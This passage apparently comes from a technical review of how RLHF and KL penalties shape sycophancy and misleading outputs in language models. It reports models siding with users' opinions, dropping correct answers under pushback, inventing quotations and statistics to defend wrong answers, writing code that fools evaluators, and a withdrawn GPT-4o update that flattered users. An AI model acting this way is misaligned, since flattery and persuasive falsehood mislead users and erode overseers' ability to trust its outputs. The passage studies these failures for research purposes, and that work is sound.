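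The flattery in fine-tuned models may have come indirectly from raters. Much of the fine-tuning data in these recipes comes from larger commercial models, which had already gone through preference training. For example, Sun and colleagues took their demonstrations from text-davinci-003, one of the two OpenAI models that nostalgebraist found to be sycophantic. A developer's reference model may therefore already reflect someone else's RLHF.

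Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that it plays a secondary role, and the results support that conclusion for these recipes. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from later reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Yao's results on the "Are you sure?" objection were more mixed. Fine-tuned Tülu 3 gave way most often, and preference training reduced this, but OLMo 2 gave way more often after each stage.

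In all three families, the answers that raters or judges chose scored higher on Yang's sycophancy direction than those they rejected, so small changes after fine-tuning don't show that the preference data was neutral. A model that already agrees 92% of the time also has little room to agree more. The factor p(1 − p) from Shapira and colleagues is 0.07 at that rate, compared with 0.21 at 30%. These recipes used direct preference optimization or a related method, so they don't show what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would have done.

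Earlier studies measured finished assistants, which had already been trained on human feedback. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users objected to an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%. Because these results measure the sycophancy of finished products in 2023, they don't show how much the reference model contributed.

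The same study examined what raters reward in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's comparison data. A language model described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points.

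### How the prompt changes the rate

A stated opinion can make a rare answer common before any training. Yao and colleagues found that, in the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the log-odds moved towards an option by two to four units more when a user or professor endorsed it than when it was only mentioned. If a model prefers the correct answer to a particular wrong one by 99 to 1, a shift of three units multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 20, which raises its share from 1% to 17%.

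The reference model's own shift toward the user's opinion uses none of the KL budget, because the KL penalty compares the trained model with the reference on the same prompt, including that opinion. Making the wrong answer certain takes 4.6 nats without the opinion in the prompt but only 1.8 nats with it.

The subject of the question also matters. Under rebuttal, fine-tuned Tülu 3 gave up 28% of its correct answers to maths questions and 80% of those to medical questions. The timing of a suggestion matters too. Yao's post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to the model's own answer.

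An average over all prompts can therefore make a common exploit look rare. Suppose users seek approval in 1% of conversations, and the reference flatters them in 80% of those and in no others. Flattery then appears in 0.8% of all conversations. A developer who assumed that rate for every prompt would expect constant flattery to require a KL of 4.8 nats per prompt, but it requires only 0.22 nats on prompts where users seek approval.

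### Common misconceptions and tailored falsehoods

An imitative falsehood is a false statement that a model repeats because people often write it. If most texts on a subject contain the same misconception, a model that predicts text well will predict the misconception too, and further training on the same kind of text won't remove it. Lin, Hilton and Evans built the TruthfulQA benchmark around this idea in 2022, using questions on topics where false beliefs are common.

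In 2026, Yao's group ran TruthfulQA on its 13 checkpoints as multiple-choice questions, with no user suggesting an answer. The pretrained OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral chose a false answer 59% to 62% of the time, and the pretrained Qwen2.5 did so 38% of the time. After fine-tuning, the rate was 55% for OLMo 2 and 50% for Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1. Preference training then changed the rate by no more than two points for either. Some of these errors probably come from ignorance rather than imitation, but accuracy alone can't separate the two. Either way, fine-tuned reference models of this size often give false answers to such questions.

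The released models also seem very confident in their answers. On a general knowledge test, the median probability they assigned to their preferred answer was between 89% and 100%, while their accuracy was between 57% and 71%. A confident wrong answer is convincing to a reader who can't check it, even though it isn't aimed at that reader.

Inventing a falsehood to persuade a particular person is a different behaviour from flattery. For example, a user mentions that she distrusts her accountant, and the model invents a tax rule and presents it as something accountants like to hide. To do this, the model must pick up on her distrust, choose a false claim that suits it and argue for that claim. People write such things in sales letters and frauds, so a pretrained model presumably gives them some probability. Fine-tuning on demonstrations of helpful answers should make them rarer still.

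Models can write persuasive falsehoods on request. For the rebuttal test, Yang's group had GPT-5.5 invent wrong answers, each with a convincing justification and a fake citation. The benchmarks described here count which option a model chooses or whose side it takes, so none of them measures how often a fine-tuned model writes such falsehoods without being asked.

A low rate of tailored falsehoods would also be hard to establish. If someone reads n answers and finds none, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The advice test used about 3,000 open-ended questions, so finding none there would show only that the rate was below about one in a thousand. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about three million answers and a judge who could recognize the falsehoods.

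### What these rates imply in nats

The formula for d(q, p) gives the least KL needed to raise a measured rate. The table lists this minimum for four measured rates and one assumed rate, along with the highest rate each could reach under a KL cap of 0.1 nats.

| Behaviour | Model | Starting rate | Highest share, 0.1-nat cap | KL if always shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the user's opinion | Fine-tuned OLMo 3 | 80% | 95% | 0.23 nats |
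| Validates the user in advice | Fine-tuned Tülu 3 | 65% | 85% | 0.43 nats |
| Gives a false answer on TruthfulQA | Fine-tuned Tülu 3 | 50% | 72% | 0.69 nats |
| Drops a correct answer at "Are you sure?" | Pretrained Llama 3.1 | At most 20% | At most 40% | At least 1.6 nats |
| Tells a falsehood tailored to the reader | Assumed, not measured | 0.1% | 4% | 6.9 nats |

Agreement, validation and common misconceptions take little KL to amplify from the fine-tuned models measured so far. Giving way to an objection that comes with no argument would take more KL if the pretrained model were the reference, because fine-tuned models already do it more often. If tailored falsehood is as rare as the table assumes, the KL penalty would restrain it more than the other behaviours.

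The TruthfulQA and "Are you sure?" rates count a model's most probable answer to each question, so they only approximate how often it would give that answer when sampling. More importantly, the KL figures are minimums, because average rates hide how much a behaviour varies across prompts. An 80% rate could mean that a model agrees 80% of the time on every prompt, or that it nearly always agrees on 80% of prompts and agrees only 1% of the time on the rest. In the second case, making the model always agree would take about 0.9 nats per prompt on average instead of 0.23, nearly all of it on the prompts where it rarely agreed before.

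Yao's evidence on firmness makes the second pattern more likely for multiple-choice questions. Post-training increased the lead of a model's preferred answer by a factor of two to twenty, so the rate for each prompt tends to be near 0 or 1. That favours the budget view, at least for short factual answers. Open-ended praise may be less concentrated, since a reply can mix approval and criticism. The averages in Yang's tables don't settle this.

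A high starting rate also makes flattery harder to remove. Lowering fine-tuned OLMo 3's agreement rate from 80% to 50% would take at least 0.22 nats of KL divergence, about as much as making it agree every time.

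## What actual training runs show about KL and misled raters

The bounds worked out so far on rates of flattery and falsehood apply only to training runs that limit KL, and many recent runs have no KL penalty. Evidence on whether raters were misled comes mainly from two human studies and one withdrawn product update.

### A controller that aims at a KL target

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a happier or more descriptive style. Raters picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, so the group let β vary during training:

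e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

β rises by 2% per update when the KL is at least 20% above the target and falls by 2% when it is at least 20% below, so doubling β takes about 35 updates.

An adaptive KL controller keeps lowering the KL coefficient β until the policy has drifted as far from the reference as the target, whereas a cap would let the policy stay closer. The policy therefore tends to use the whole KL allowance, moving toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

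The KL targets were also far above the cap of about 0.1 nats that would keep a one-in-a-million exploit rare. Ziegler and his co-authors chose 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for happy text. With 6 nats, a policy can produce in every sample a behavior that the reference produces once in 400. Each continuation had only 24 tokens, so the targets allowed 0.25 to 0.42 nats per token. At the lower rate, a 500-token answer would reach 125 nats.

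The KL penalty was meant partly to keep the policy where the reward model was still reliable, and partly to keep the text coherent, because the raters judged only style. Without it, the model wrote text like "easily easily easily". But the penalty guaranteed little else. In one overnight run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while training still kept the model close to natural language. The instructions told raters to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The reference model had been trained on a large collection of books, so explicit passages were presumably not rare in its output.

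### From a small β to none

Most later projects fixed β instead. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes choosing β "in an ad-hoc way" to land in a KL range that seemed reasonable, and most runs used 0.02. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports the best human ratings at a β of 0.01 to 0.02.

Open-source training libraries now suggest much smaller values. The verl library leaves the KL term off by default, and its documentation recommends using it for GRPO with a coefficient of 0.001. An OpenRLHF documentation example that trains a model on maths problems uses 0.00001.

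In the exact solution, the KL can't exceed the reward gained divided by β. The table applies this limit to a gain of one point.

| Recipe | β | Most KL that one extra point of reward can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | 0.1 | 10 nats |
| open-instruct, the codebase in Lambert's lecture | 0.05 | 20 nats |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries of Reddit posts | 0.03 | 33 nats |
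| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | 0.02 | 50 nats |
| verl, setting for GRPO | 0.001 | 1,000 nats |
| OpenRLHF, maths example | 0.00001 | 100,000 nats |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because reward scales differ and some recipes subtract the penalty from the reward while others add it to the training loss. Even so, none of these values amounts to a tight budget. In most of these recipes, the length of training and the size of each update probably determine the final KL more than β does. Ziegler's group trained against a known reward so that they could estimate the exact solution, and after two million continuations there was still a significant gap between the trained policy and that solution.

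Many recipes have since dropped the penalty. Lambert's lecture shows a run in which OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. β was zero, so training recorded the KL but did nothing to limit it. Over about a million episodes the reward climbed, while the KL rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this a healthy curve and says that practitioners watch the KL because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

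Lambert gives further examples from 2026 of recipes without a KL penalty. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert's group found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe. Lambert also says that the Kimi K2 and K3 recipes have no KL penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues list K2 among those that keep it.

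Newer methods for stabilizing these runs exclude tokens whose probability has changed too much between the policy that generated the training samples and the policy being updated. This keeps each update consistent with its data, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the original reference over thousands of updates.

Reinforcement learning has some tendency to stay close to the starting model even without a KL penalty. Lambert reports that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that, among the policies that solve a new task, it settles on ones with a low KL from the starting model. This may give some protection against rare exploits but would give none against common ones, because the nearest policy with a high reward may be one that flatters more often.

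Most recipes without a KL penalty use rewards that a program can check, so there is no rater to flatter. Lambert considers these rewards much less prone to overoptimization. This training can still change how a model treats users. Yang and colleagues measured an 11.7-point rise in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions during this stage, and Ackermann's group lists OLMo 3 among the recipes that dropped the KL penalty. The missing penalty may not have mattered, since a rise of this size requires only 0.06 nats of KL divergence.

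### What happens when the reference moves

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference to the current policy. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so the exact solution after i rounds is the same as for a single run with β divided by i.

The total KL grows faster than the number of rounds. For a small tilt, the KL from the reference is roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2β², so dividing β by i multiplies the KL by about i². In the earlier example, five rounds raise flattery from 30% to 76%. Adding up the KL of each round gives 0.1 nats, but the final policy is 0.45 nats from the original. A company that used each released model as the reference for the next would accumulate drift in the same way.

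Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and following general instructions. The gold standard was a large reward model for the summaries and GPT-4.1 nano for the instructions. The table shows how often each model's answers beat a reference answer.

| Task | Model | Before reinforcement learning | KL penalty, fixed reference | KL penalty, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
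| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 20.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.3% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

The formula doesn't predict the large gains from resets on summaries. For Pythia 1B, the group tried β values of 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and 0.03 to 0.08 without. A run of 1,500 steps with a reset every 200 has eight rounds, so a β of 0.3 should act like a β of about 0.04 in a single run, within the range they tried. Yet resets gave a higher gold score than any fixed β without resets. They also beat a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/i in round i, even though its exact solution in every round is the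 same as with resets.

The formula assumes that each round reaches its optimum, but the path there appears to matter. Ackermann et al. found that late in each round the gradient shrinks and the reward model predicts the gold model's preferences better, so the next round begins where the reward model is more accurate. They also suggest that the new reference keeps the policy near the good answers it just found. On general instructions, resets made little difference, and they gave worse results for the largest model.

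The gain may not mean the summaries got better. The gold model supplied both the training preferences and the final scores, so summaries that exploit its biases would also score higher. If raters like flattery, the policy can become more flattering, and the KL penalty then measures further drift from that policy instead of the original.

### Raters who preferred copied summaries

The 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues also contains an early case of raters rewarding a shortcut during training with a KL penalty. They trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, with 60,000 human labels for each task. Sentences copied whole from the source made up 98% of the sentences in the trained model's news summaries and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries.

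Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. The instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Ziegler's group suspects that some raters looked for copied text because it was a quick way to check accuracy.

The group also measured how often a summary opened with the same three words as its source, before and after training. The share rose from 10.4% to 77.6% on news articles and from 1.3% to 28.3% on Reddit posts. By the formula for d(q, p), these changes required a KL of at least 1.2 nats per summary on news articles and 0.64 on Reddit posts. The odds of a copied opening rose about 30-fold in both cases.

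A small reward advantage could have caused this. If training had reached the exact solution and every copied opening had earned the same bonus, that bonus would have been 0.34 points for news and 0.10 for Reddit, on a scale where the reference's scores had a standard deviation of 1.

Collecting new comparisons didn't stop the copying. The group retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, using raters' judgements of the current policy's summaries, and the raters kept choosing copies. Adam Gleave and his critic agreed that repeated feedback fails in this kind of case, because the reward model is predicting the raters correctly.

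The shortcut did little harm, and it made the summaries more accurate because what the raters preferred happened to be more truthful. When members of the team checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the source supported everything in 29 of the trained model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries, compared with 6 of each for the untrained model.

### Raters who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied tasks where they could check raters' judgments against known answers. In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

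Wen's group started with two 7-billion-parameter reference models. One was Llama 2, fine-tuned on 531 examples of answers with arguments, and the other was DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on 2,148 correct programs. The group then trained them with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about reading questions, and the other on about 39,000 comparisons from the chatbot site now called LMArena.

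The study had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the programming reward went to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other.

Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgements, never saw the same question twice, and did not know which model had written an answer. Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely improved in any of them.

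| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved | Least KL for the change in that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 0.12 nats |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 0.11 nats |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% | 0.07 nats |

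The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved covers only questions both models got wrong, so it compares how convincing the two models' mistakes were. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators became less accurate than chance at judging answers. The decline was widespread, as between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after training. They didn't put in less effort, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

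The last column of the table applies the formula for d(q, p) to the change in approval among wrong answers. Each figure is a minimum, and the trained models had probably drifted much further, since their arguments and code had changed in many other ways. The minimums are small because 30% to 47% of the reference models' wrong answers in this comparison already persuaded an evaluator before any reinforcement learning.

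The evaluators' comments help explain the rise. Both reading models invented evidence, but the reference model's inventions were sometimes nonsense or irrelevant to its answer, while the trained model wrote quotations with plausible statistics. The trained model also defended one answer throughout, whereas the reference model sometimes argued for one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained model used common exploits in a more polished form, and the changes resemble ordinary improvements in writing. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent them would probably also have prevented clearer arguments for correct answers.

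For programs, it is less clear that training amplified something the reference model already did often. After training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the reference's program passed 58.3% of the full tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%, but only the trained model's program fooled the evaluator. Nobody measured how often the reference wrote programs of this kind.

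Wen's group also trained models with rewards for truly correct answers and programs, and tested them on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the models misled evaluators far less often. The original result therefore came mainly from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning alone.

The paper says that training followed common RLHF practice, which would usually include a small KL penalty, but it gives neither β nor the final KL. Someone could still estimate the KL for the programming model, because the trained model is public. Its model card, *MisleadLM-code* (Wen, 2024), lists DeepSeek-Coder as the starting point. The estimate would require samples from the trained model and the probabilities that both the trained model and its fine-tuned reference assign to them. Using the raw DeepSeek-Coder as the reference would include the drift from supervised fine-tuning.

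The result may not carry over to today's assistants. A reading model fine-tuned on 531 examples is a weak reference, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. But the study is direct evidence that standard RLHF can raise people's approval of wrong answers even when no one designed the reward to do that.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users excessively. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Standard evaluations looked good, and early users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured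 sycophancy.

On this account, the reward was the cause, and a fixed β does not protect against a change in the reward. Suppose the main signal scores praise of the weak business plan 1β lower than criticism, and user ratings score it 2β higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, exponential tilting lowers praise from 30% to 22%. With equal weights, the same β raises it to 41%. The KL from the reference is about 0.015 nats in the first case and 0.03 in the second, so a developer watching the KL would have little reason to suspect that the model had become more flattering.

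In the same example, measuring the model's behaviour matters more than measuring the KL divergence. A developer who asked the model for opinions on a hundred weak plans would expect about 22 favourable replies before the change and 41 after it.

### Choosing β by what raters like

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also used human ratings to guide the choice of β. Ratings were best at a β of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. This supports the view that some penalty improves training, because text that raters dislike becomes common without one.

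The best-rated β does not necessarily protect raters from being misled. In Wen's study, approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness hardly changed, so a developer who had only the ratings would have recorded each run as an improvement. If a smaller β makes the model's mistakes more persuasive, raters may score its outputs higher for that reason, and a search for the best-rated β would then select it.

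Separating the two effects would require training the same reference model at several values of β, recording the KL each run reaches, and having evaluators judge answers whose correctness is known. Wen's group counted evaluators' errors but did not vary β, and the InstructGPT team varied β but did not measure how often raters approved wrong answers.
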